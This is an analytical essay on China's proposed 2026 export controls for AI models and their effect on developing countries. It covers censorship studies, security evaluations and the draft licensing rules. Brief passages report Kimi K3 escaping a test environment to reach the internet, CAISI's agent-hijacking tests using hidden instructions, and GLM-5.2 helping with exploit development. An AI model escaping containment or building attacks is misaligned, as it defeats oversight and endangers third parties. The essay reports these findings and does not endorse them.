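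None of these figures is strong evidence about poorer countries. *The Asia Business Daily* puts 47 percent of OpenRouter's users in the United States in 2025 and 6 percent in China. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of the platform's traffic, found that 83 percent of tokens were in English. Yicai Global points out that the data leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organisations run on their own servers. Beijing recommends this last use to developing countries.

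Token counts also overstate how many people use the models. Automated agents sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, and the average agent request in October was about 24 times as long as a human one. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of all tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money.

### A supplier that can withhold the next model

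According to Semafor's later account of the Geneva summit, China's unspoken message was that it can be "the more reliable partner" as America pulls back from many regulatory bodies. PBS carried a similar reading of Xi's Shanghai speech by the consultant George Chen. Reliability is harder to promise than a low price, because a supplier can come to seem unreliable without doing anything. A health ministry planning a records system for the next ten years has to consider what its supplier could do, and the July talks gave it a reason to worry about China as well as the United States.

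Tan notes that China can already block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology, and even unwind completed deals, under rules on overseas transactions that it strengthened on 1 July. Nikkei Asia's article makes the wider point that nothing guarantees Chinese companies will keep providing their models to outsiders indefinitely.

But China's proposed restrictions gave foreign users more warning than the June order, which was issued at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled its targets within hours. When the July talks became public, officials had decided nothing and were perhaps considering limits only on future models. The October draft came with a month of consultation. Foreign users therefore had time to download whatever was available. A ban on publishing the next Chinese model would leave every existing installation running, though each would gradually fall behind newer models.

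How much losing access to new releases would matter depends on the user. Programmers abandon old models quickly. GLM-5.1 handled 345 billion tokens on 17 June, the day Z.ai published the weights of its successor, and 67 billion two days later. The four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November had all come out after mid-June. Losing the next release would soon hurt a software company in Nairobi that competes with firms abroad, but a clinic that uses a model to summarise notes in Swahili could keep using its current one for years.

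The October draft does not seem to have driven OpenRouter's customers away from Chinese models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens in the week before the draft came out, and American ones 19.0 trillion. In the week to 22 November the figures were 111.2 trillion and 19.2 trillion. This is weak evidence, though, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and so have little reason to care whether a supplier will still be there in two years. A government choosing a base for its national-language model has much more reason to care, and a weekly token count would not show its doubts.

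Richer countries have alternatives to Chinese models. South Korea has a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that self-sufficient economies, such as those in the Middle East, would try to build their own. Triolo also mentioned the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. Most low-income countries can't pay for a national frontier model, and an American API has the weakness that the June order exposed. A Chinese model could still be their best option, even if it might have no successor. If so, Beijing would lose more support over doubts about reliability in Seoul or Riyadh than in Lusaka, which is not quite what Semafor's sentence implies.

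China also has a practical reason to keep publishing weights. IAPP argues that Beijing can't afford enough computing power to run everyone's AI centrally, and that open weights leave this cost to the countries that use them. The October draft would exempt API access, but if foreign users had to rely on it, Chinese companies would need to find the chips to serve them. Those users would also depend again on the kind of access that disappeared on 12 June.

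### What a licence does to a public good

China's 2025 action plan calls AI an "international public good". Economists define a public good as non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can stop others from using it). Street lighting is the usual example. A non-rival good that its owner can stop people from using, such as a subscription television channel, is a club good.

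| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep users out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | Hardly, once copies have spread | Close to a public good |
| Weights given only to approved recipients | No | Yes, unless they leak | Club good |
| API access | Yes, because each answer takes up chips | Yes | Private good |

A licence requirement would leave models non-rival, because they would be as easy to copy as before. It would change how excludable they are, to a degree that depends on what officials license. Officials might license publication, in which case anyone anywhere could download an approved model, and it would become a public good a few weeks or months late. A model they refused to approve would stay a private asset. Or they might license each foreign recipient, as conventional export controls often do for machines. That can't work with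 a public download page, because the publisher does not know who is downloading the file or where they will send it. Moonshot could comply only by taking the page down and giving the weights to named customers, which would make the weights a club good.

Markets tend to supply too few public goods, such as open models, because producers can't charge everyone who benefits. Governments usually respond by paying for these goods. Licensing would also worsen the shortage, by adding paperwork, delay and the risk of refusal for companies that already give their products away. Alibaba could probably absorb this, but a start-up that depends on selling access to its own models might stop publishing them.

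The obvious reply is that, unlike with street lighting, it is a problem that nobody can keep criminals from using published weights. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei Asia that suspensions and prescreening work poorly on open models because people can replicate the models. A government could sincerely believe in public goods and still refuse to publish a model that can find ways to hack power stations.

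Chinese officials also use the phrase "public goods" more loosely than economists do. When Xi spoke of "public goods on AI" in 2025, he meant cooperation on such things as rules and standards, which Beijing could keep providing even if it restricted every new model. The restrictions would not contradict that use of the phrase. But the offer is valuable to developing countries because open models are public goods in the stricter sense, which means a ministry can use them without anyone's permission. Under a licensing system, this would still be true of models already published, but it would be true of a new model only if a Chinese official approved it.

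## The argument that restrictions and the offer can coexist

China's commerce ministry denies that export controls conflict with sharing AI. When it published the October draft, its spokesperson promised that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely. A week later, the state broadcaster's social media account Yuyuan Tantian made the same case in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'China AI ban' about?", 2026), concluding that a security floor and open cooperation can coexist within one set of rules. On 16 November, the day after the consultation closed, the state-run site China.com.cn published a commentary that rejected the label "export barrier" in its headline.

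The argument has four premises: the most capable models carry security risks that ordinary ones do not; development work rarely needs the most capable models; a state can therefore hold back a few systems and share the rest; and requiring an export licence is not the same as banning exports. If all four are true, a district hospital in Malawi loses nothing when Beijing withholds a model that can hack into power stations' computer systems.

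Beijing held that development and security depend on each other long before it proposed the controls. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this position to 2014, when Xi declared that security rests on development and that a country cannot develop without first being secure. China's generative AI regulation also gives the two equal emphasis. Webster thought in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The principle makes Chinese policy look consistent, but it is compatible with almost any restriction, mild or severe.

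### Holding back a few models and sharing the rest

Most customers already settle for models less advanced than the best available. Trivium China observes that Chinese models are spreading because they are good enough and cheap enough for many low-risk uses. According to an estimate quoted by DW, 98 percent of customers would not find a difference of 1 or 2 percent "worth paying 10 to 20 times more". The figure seems to be a rough guess, but it is plausible for work such as drafting letters or answering farmers' questions. This demand also gives Beijing a reason to limit its restrictions. Trivium warned that cutting off every new release could "tank China's global competitiveness".

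Holding a model back might also only delay its release, because a frontier model becomes an ordinary one within a year or two. The ministry promises to take technologies off the export catalogue once they are no longer advanced. If it does so quickly, developing countries would still get each model, but late. Past revisions give little indication of how quickly it would act. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, the ministries deleted three entries in July 2025, all on building technology, including two on traditional Chinese building. A limit set at today's frontier and left unchanged for three years would probably cover many ordinary models.

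Yuyuan Tantian also argues that the Chinese draft is fairer than Washington's AI diffusion framework of January 2025, since withdrawn. The framework sorted buyers of advanced chips and some model weights by country, whereas the draft sorts technologies by measurable properties. That difference would matter to a country Washington distrusts. But China's commerce ministry also promises extra help with exports needed for cooperation among members of WAICO, a China-led body that governments must join to get that help.

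A licence requirement is not legally a ban. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could apply to export restricted technologies, though not prohibited ones. Clear rules might even increase exports. The founder of an AI start-up with foreign business customers told Cailian Press, in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), that smaller firms had been guessing where the legal limits lay and had held back abroad to be safe.

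The effect of the restrictions depends on how officials handle licence applications. The June order on Fable was formally a licence requirement too, and it shut off the model for everyone. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), judged that Beijing was not stopping the outflow but was making clear that it could. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable. That would still fit the coexistence argument, which already accepts that the strongest models will be restricted. The dispute is about how many models Beijing will count among the strongest.

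### Why Beijing fears the strongest models

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it shared the model only with selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, recounts that the model had already found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices run on open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's partners could use the model to find and repair such flaws quickly, while Chinese security firms had to search on their own, which would cost more and leave systems exposed for longer.

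By August, Chinese officials saw Anthropic's Mythos model as a potential offensive weapon and resented that the company denied China access even for ordinary use, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In one assessment, the model's attack code worked on the first attempt more than 83 percent of the time. AsiaOne reported that the two governments have since set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. This suggests that the worry is more than a pretext.

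Trivium explains why this would make Beijing want to keep Chinese models from foreigners as well as improve its own defences. The US government can presumably already use Mythos and would gain little from a Chinese equivalent. But if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, Americans without access to the best US models could use it to attack China. Others could use it to attack third countries, and China would take the blame. The commerce ministry similarly says it worries about AI that writes and mutates malicious code reaching "non-state actors".

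The argument that the restrictions and the offer can coexist requires the restrictions to target a small class of models. They would do so if Trivium is right that Beijing wants the kind of power over dangerous tools that Washington has.

### Companies, engineers and know-how

Beijing also worries about losing the companies and people that build AI. Its test case was Manus, a start-up whose AI agent ran on Western language models. Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company, as Crellin (2026) recounts in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal in a one-line statement. During the review, the authorities had barred Manus's chief executive and chief researcher from leaving China, according to Knobloch in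 *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*. In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and would operate independently again, as Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

Two broader measures followed the April order. In May, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). On 1 July, a State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) says it covers technology a company transfers by licensing it or sending staff abroad, even if nobody buys a stake. Tan notes that Beijing also set up a channel for reporting attempts to evade export controls, for example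 through third countries. Tan calls possible limits on models "the logical extension of a strategy years in the making".

Most of this supports the claim that Beijing can tighten control without hurting ordinary users, because the measures concern who owns Chinese AI companies and where their engineers go. For example, Meta's inability to buy Manus does not hurt a university in Accra that downloads Qwen.

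Training may be an exception. The July regulation bars investors from transferring export-prohibited technology through cross-border training or technical guidance, according to The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal*. A course on fine-tuning published models should still be allowed. But a Chinese company that had invested in a foreign data centre would have to check the prohibited list before teaching its partner more advanced methods, and the October draft would make that list longer.

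### The battery comparison

China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and sells them almost everywhere, but in July 2025 it added the technology for making their cathodes (positive electrodes) to the restricted section of its export catalogue, along with several methods of extracting lithium. CSET took the additions as a sign that China was confident it led the world in these technologies. The commerce ministry had opened the consultation on 2 January, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, so the draft took about six months to become a rule.

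The ministry's October draft would leave products made with the listed technologies outside the controls. A bus company in Nairobi could keep buying Chinese batteries, because it doesn't need to know how to make the cathode. A solar executive, speaking anonymously to Global Times, described the approach as "fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones".

The comparison works well for API access, because the customer buys the model's answers much as the bus company buys batteries, and the weights and training methods stay in China.

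The argument fails for open weights. A battery buyer can't copy the battery, but anyone who downloads a model's weights has the working system and can duplicate it for almost nothing, alter it and run it for other people. The developer can still keep its training data and methods secret, but the model's abilities, such as finding flaws in a power company's software, are in the file itself. Officials can restrict cathode technology and leave batteries on the market, but they can't publish a model's weights and also keep its abilities from foreigners. If Beijing followed the battery pattern strictly, it would sell access to its models and keep the weights, which would leave developing countries with access that a supplier can shut off.

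Even with batteries, restricting know-how hurts countries that want to make them and not just import them. Beijing presents open AI as a way for countries to build up their own abilities, so it can't treat them all as mere users of a finished product.

### Defending a national network

The weakest of the four premises is that poorer countries do not need frontier models. For most work, a model only has to be good enough for a task that stays the same from year to year, but someone defending a network has to keep up with whatever model the attacker is using.

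IDC's complaint on China's behalf applies more strongly to a country like Zambia, which depends on much of the same open-source software and has far fewer specialists to search it for flaws. A Chinese security researcher quoted by ChinaTalk expected models like Mythos to let amateurs carry out attacks that once took skilled people months. Even a place in Project Glasswing would be expensive, because Anthropic planned to charge participants $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, about 36 times DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro in June. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source developers argued in April that Anthropic should release Mythos so that every defender could use it.

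Zambia would get some protection without having the model. When the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw that Mythos has found, everyone who installs the update benefits. These repairs do not protect a tax office's custom-built software or old machines that nobody updates. Weaker models can find some flaws too, as the open-weight Kimi K2.7 did in Anthropic's tests after the June order. It is unknown how much such a model would help a defender against an attacker with Mythos.

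Publishing a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would help Zambia's defenders, but it would also give the tool to anyone who wanted to attack them. It would be better to lend the strongest model to vetted defenders abroad, as Anthropic does with its partners. The promised help for WAICO members might allow this. But the October draft would restrict AI-aided vulnerability discovery, so a Chinese company would probably need a licence to export such a model. Xi's pledges in Shanghai also covered weather warnings but not network defence. And Chinese officials who resent being refused Mythos for ordinary use would find it hard to convince Zambia that it can manage without the Chinese version.

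### Working in a language with little text

Models learn a language from text, and there is vastly more text in English or Chinese than in Bemba, one of Zambia's main languages. Large models partly make up for the shortage by applying what they have learned from other languages, which small models generally do less well. Many models also break words in languages like Bemba into more tokens, so the same paragraph takes more computation to process. A health ministry may therefore need a much larger model to write leaflets in Bemba than in English, even though the task is harmless.

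A big model can be an older one, though. Fine-tuning a good open model on carefully chosen Bemba text may well achieve more than waiting for the next release, and Chinese companies have already published large models that could serve as the base. Limits on future models would not prevent that work. If API access stayed open, as the draft provides, the ministry could also send non-confidential leaflets to a stronger model for translation. The premise is more plausible here than in network defence, at least for a few years.

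The restrictions and the offer are harder to reconcile over a longer period, because harmless and dangerous abilities tend to improve together. According to Anthropic's account of Mythos, as summarised by ChinaTalk, some of the model's hacking skills came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. Such improvements are likely to make models better at Bemba too. If Beijing withheld a model because of its hacking skills, Bemba speakers would also miss out on its better Bemba, unless the developer could first remove the dangerous skills and keep the rest.

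## The argument that the offer was weak from the start

If China's offer was never worth much, export restrictions can't take much away from it. The main sceptics are US officials, Washington analysts and academics who test Chinese models. They criticised the offer mostly without export controls in mind, so they have not quite made this argument, and some of their criticisms suggest that restrictions would matter more.

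### Dependence on Chinese infrastructure

The US State Department warned Semafor about dependency on Chinese infrastructure, calling it "a familiar pattern". Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department staffer now at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, compared open models to Huawei, which built telecom networks across the developing world. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, she told a panel after the June order that China can supply both the models and the underlying infrastructure, either free or far more cheaply than its rivals. Widespread adoption in poorer countries could create a "Huawei model on steroids", leaving them reliant on equipment that does not work with American systems.

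A phone network ties its owner to the seller because the masts, switches and software have to work together, and replacing one part often means replacing others. A data centre full of Huawei's AI computers could do the same. A file of weights doesn't tie its user to the seller in this way, because a ministry can copy Qwen from Alibaba's cloud to an American one, or to a server in its own basement, and still have the same model.

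Developers can also change models. Uganda's Sunflower, a language model that handles several local languages, is built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Munga (2026) recounts in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that its developer switched to Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who can't read. The developer would have had to repeat the fine-tuning, but the collection of Ugandan-language text, which is probably harder to replace, works with any base model.

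Weinstein's comparison therefore holds when the model comes as part of a package. Paul Triolo told DW that the networks Huawei and other Chinese companies have already built give China a significant advantage in developing countries. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University argued in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* that AI could extend the Belt and Road model, particularly if open-source cooperation requires new infrastructure. It usually will require new infrastructure in a country with hardly any data centres. Such a country could still move the weights, but it may have nowhere else to host them.

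A country that relies on one supplier suffers more when that supplier holds something back, so dependence is also an odd reason to think restrictions unimportant. The United States has the same problem. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, said on the panel that after the June order much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". China's Washington embassy told Semafor that Beijing opposes "imposing technological barriers", but the October draft makes that position harder to defend.

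### Kyle Chan on substance

Semafor also quotes the technology analyst Kyle Chan, who wrote in the newsletter High Capacity that "China's AI diplomacy efforts don't have much substance", although he considered the moves symbolically significant. He compared Beijing's ambition to Android, the phone software that Google lets other manufacturers use, and the United States to Apple. Android runs most of the world's phones, so the comparison is not dismissive.

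Chan is much more positive about the models themselves. In a Brookings Institution podcast on 30 July, *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) put their abilities at "something like 90%" of an American model's, at a fraction of the cost. He said that users also gain control, because they can adapt a downloaded model to their own data, and that openness had helped Chinese models catch up in global reach while they still trailed in quality. The 90% figure is a rule of thumb, and he was describing users everywhere, including Americans. His complaint is about what the government has added to the models, and he does not say that the whole offer is empty.

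In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies calls the organization (WAICO) mostly a "container" for AI activities that China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan considers the likely impact of China's training and other capacity-building an open question.

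The Canadian think tank CIGI is more optimistic. Its paper *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* predicts that China will pay for much of the training, technical help and infrastructure, drawing on its experience of creating the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank. Those banks show that China can build an international institution, but they have capital from their members to lend, whereas WAICO is not a bank.

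The evidence for the models is stronger. Munga cites a count of more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 for Google's models. Chatham House cites an estimate of nearly one billion Qwen downloads and argues that this reach strengthens China's bid to write international AI rules through WAICO. These figures don't show how much of the use is in poor countries, but they do show that developers find the models useful.

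If Chan is right that the models are the substantial part of China's offer and the diplomacy is thin, the restrictions are more serious, because withholding new models would leave developing countries with the diplomacy.

### Censorship in the answers

Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. To measure the effect, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media, and asked each question 100 times.

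DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of questions asked in Chinese, and another Chinese model, BaiChuan, refused 60 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

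Pan and Xu also tested 30 less sensitive topics and found a much smaller gap in refusals, which suggests that the models were avoiding sensitive subjects, not simply unable to answer. They caution that they can't prove regulation was the cause. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what users would see today.

The political slant of Chinese models seems to depend a good deal on the language used, and few people in Lusaka will question a model in Chinese. CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards institute NIST, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and measured the share of Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share averaged about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar split. Reviewers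 read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to politically sensitive prompts, and found propaganda framing in 94 percent of Qwen's and 78 percent of DeepSeek's. In a wider comparison, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or slanted their answers in Chinese.

Two other studies found evidence to the contrary. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers gave three Chinese chatbots more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and got almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi did worse in English than in Chinese on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, so he has a stake in which answers count as right, but that doesn't explain the difference between languages.

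Part of the disagreement may come from testing different versions of the models. A company can add filters to its chatbot that do not come with the downloaded weights, and UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* notes that the online and downloadable versions of Kimi behaved differently. However, CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights even when researchers ran the model on their own machines.

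Newer tests suggest that the problem varies by model. *InfoOps Bench* (July 2026) tested 19 Chinese and Western models with 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Ten models treated these claims much like any other political topic. The two Chinese laboratories scored low on willingness to help with political content, which the researchers attribute partly to censorship.

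Many users who want a cheap model will care little that it refuses to discuss Tiananmen, and a clinic summarising patient notes will never notice. Slanted answers on ordinary subjects are harder to spot. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, which tested models from ten companies in several languages, describes subtle guidance on religion, culture and China's global reputation. CEIAS cites a study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. Semafor gives the example of an economic agency that researches semiconductor policy with a DeepSeek-based assistant and gets Beijing's view of Taiwan's chip industry mixed into the analysis. One group of testers got such a result.

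The US government has published less about censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August to ask about reports that CAISI had stopped releasing its findings on the subject. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study it. CAISI's July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards, but none on political content.

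### Security

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the more useful report for a cautious ministry because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, as the ministry would. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker.

None of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The comparison with other open-weight models is the relevant one for users who want to run a model on their own machines.

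GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards against misuse than the American models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone hosting an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway, so weak safeguards are mainly a danger to people other than the host. Beijing therefore has a reason to hold models back, though weak safeguards give a hospital little reason to avoid using one.

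Two other reports affect users more directly. CEIAS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. A bank should have its engineers check code from any model, but many small organisations won't. Khanna's letter also mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported it said K3 was very good at pursuing a goal by any means and lacked the guardrails to stop it. That would worry anyone planning to give the model access to government systems.

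US officials also fear that the models contain hidden backdoors that would send users' data to China. No solid evidence has established that such backdoors exist, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). That is little comfort when nobody can read a trillion-parameter model line by line, but this is also true of American models.

### Altering the weights

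Samm Sacks replies that some Chinese models will answer questions abroad that they might not answer inside China, and CAISI's results by language broadly support this. Sacks also says that users can alter any remaining restrictions, but this is harder to check.

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, recently tested whether a model trained on a Chinese model's output also picks up its censorship. Albergotti reports that CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The censorship did not carry over to the new model. For example, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's said evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

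This supports Sacks only indirectly, since CTGT trained a separate model instead of editing the original. It covers one pair of models, and CTGT can't explain why the censorship disappeared. The company also sells models made this way, although the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models.

CTGT has specialists who knew which answers to look for. An education ministry with two engineers could fix a refusal about Tiananmen once a teacher complained, but it would be much less likely to notice, and so to remove, a slant in answers about religion or tourism. The poorest users have the right to alter the weights, but they will often depend on somebody else to publish a corrected version.

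### Western models have biases too

Good evidence supports Noema's point about the built-in behaviours of Western models. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and judged how favourable each description was. The results differed between Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models, but American models also differed significantly from each other on progressive values.

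Chinese state media have influenced American models as well. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a Nature paper in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 84 percent. To see how this could happen, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time.

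A second study that Osmonbekov covers matters more to people living under other governments. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, one or more of them from DeepSeek and the rest American, for political criticism of various leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer the testers requested against Donald Trump and none against Cambodia's king, even though the testers were in Australia. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can avoid these refusals.

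Noema is right that no supplier offers a neutral model, but on Chinese politics some models are much less neutral than others. Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affected refusals much more than the language of the question did, and Chinese companies are legally required to censor. For a Cambodian activist, an American model could still be less helpful than a Chinese one, and an open-weight model from either country could at least be corrected.

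### What the United States offers instead

The American alternatives raise similar concerns. Munga notes that Washington's AI Action Plan calls for exporting the full American technology stack, from chips to models, to partners abroad. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of companies to assemble such packages with government support. A country that buys one gets its infrastructure and models from the same foreign suppliers, which is what Weinstein fears from China. Low-income countries would also need loans to buy one.

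Pax Silica includes some developing countries, and Axios reported that 35 countries had signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity. The group wants to reduce reliance on Chinese technology, but its focus on chips and minerals limits what it can offer most low-income countries. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, has called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". That position will not appeal to governments that like open models because they want more control.

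The "trusted partner" access that the G7 discussed in June reaches even fewer countries. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates* (2026) points out that poorer countries were not consulted on the idea. Washington could also withdraw this access, as it did with Fable in June.

Meta's promise of aggressive pricing could help more people, because anyone who can pay could benefit wherever Meta sells its service. But Osmonbekov describes Meta's newer Muse Spark as proprietary, unlike Llama. A low price on a closed model saves users money but doesn't give them a copy to keep.

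| American offer | Who can use it | Can someone later cut off access? | Does it reach low-income countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack exports | Buyers of chips and data centres | Partly, through parts, updates and closed models | Only with outside finance |
| Pax Silica | Member countries | It mainly concerns supply chains | Little, so far |
| "Trusted partner" access | Countries Washington trusts | Yes | They had no part in the G7 talks |
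| Cheap access to Meta's closed models | Paying customers where Meta sells it | Yes | Possibly, if the service is available |
| Open-weight models such as Gemma | Anyone who can download and run them | No, for existing copies | Yes, as in Uganda |

The last row is the closest match to China's offer, and Washington's diplomacy had little to do with it. Google publishes Gemma, and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss. According to CAISI's figures, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as Kimi K2 Thinking had in its own. The American non-profit Ai2 goes further than the leading Chinese developers by also releasing source code and information about the training data for its OLMo models.

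American open models would make China's proposed export restrictions less damaging for some users. A developer in Kampala who needs a small speech model for phones already has a good American option, but a university that wants to adapt a model close to the frontier still depends mostly on Chinese releases.

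## What the October 2026 draft rules would restrict

Under the rules that two Chinese ministries proposed on 16 October 2026, a university in Kampala could still download Chinese models close to the frontier. Developers would need a licence to publish the most advanced models, but the commerce ministry promises to grant it almost as soon as a company files. The ministries would more tightly control exports in which a Chinese company installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's own servers.

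### From the May roundtable to the October draft

The legal experts who met in May suggested three levels of control: a simple filing, security reviews, and a ban on publication. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before any draft existed, treats this as only one unofficial proposal. It still advises businesses that depend on a Chinese open model to keep a backup provider, because not everyone might be able to download the weights of future releases immediately.

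The proposals that the Financial Times reported in July were more specific and would limit downloads of weights but not online services. According to TechRepublic, officials also asked companies whether to bar foreign firms such as Qualcomm and TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. It added that these ideas could enter the next revision of China's export catalogue. They did so in October, although Thorbecke in The Straits Times called the draft a "surprise proposal".

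The draft follows the July report in treating weights and services differently, but it is milder on two points. Companies would get a simplified licence for publishing AI technology, and another for having their chips made abroad. The ministry's spokesperson said in the question-and-answer statement that officials had listened to major companies before publishing the draft. The spokesperson did not name the companies or give dates, but the statement is the closest the ministry has come to confirming the July talks. The two concessions suggest that some of the companies' objections influenced the draft.

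The October draft also sorts technologies into three levels: free to export, restricted and prohibited. It is less strict on open releases than the lawyers' scheme, because a developer publishing an advanced model would get a near-automatic licence instead of a security review. Whether a model is prohibited depends on its training data, so a very capable model could still be published if it was trained on ordinary text.

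### The draft list and the registration duty

China's export catalogue lists technologies that companies may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The ministries have revised it repeatedly since 2001. The current version, which CSET has translated, combines a full text from December 2023 with changes made in July 2025.

Announcement No. 48 of the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026), issued jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's export control lists, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. Anyone could comment on the scope, the thresholds and the simplified procedures until 15 November, so the ministries could still change any of the numbers below.

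Since 16 October, the announcement has also required companies to register on a ministry website before exporting any of the listed technologies, until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The requirement covers exports that had begun but not finished by that date, and the ministry can add other cases by notice.

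Exporters have to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The ministry says it wants to learn what companies are exporting and to guard against risks. These questions suit a contract with a single customer but not a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly registered open releases, so officials must have found some way to accommodate them.

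### Which models count as restricted

Rong lists the tests for large models. The core technology of a model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

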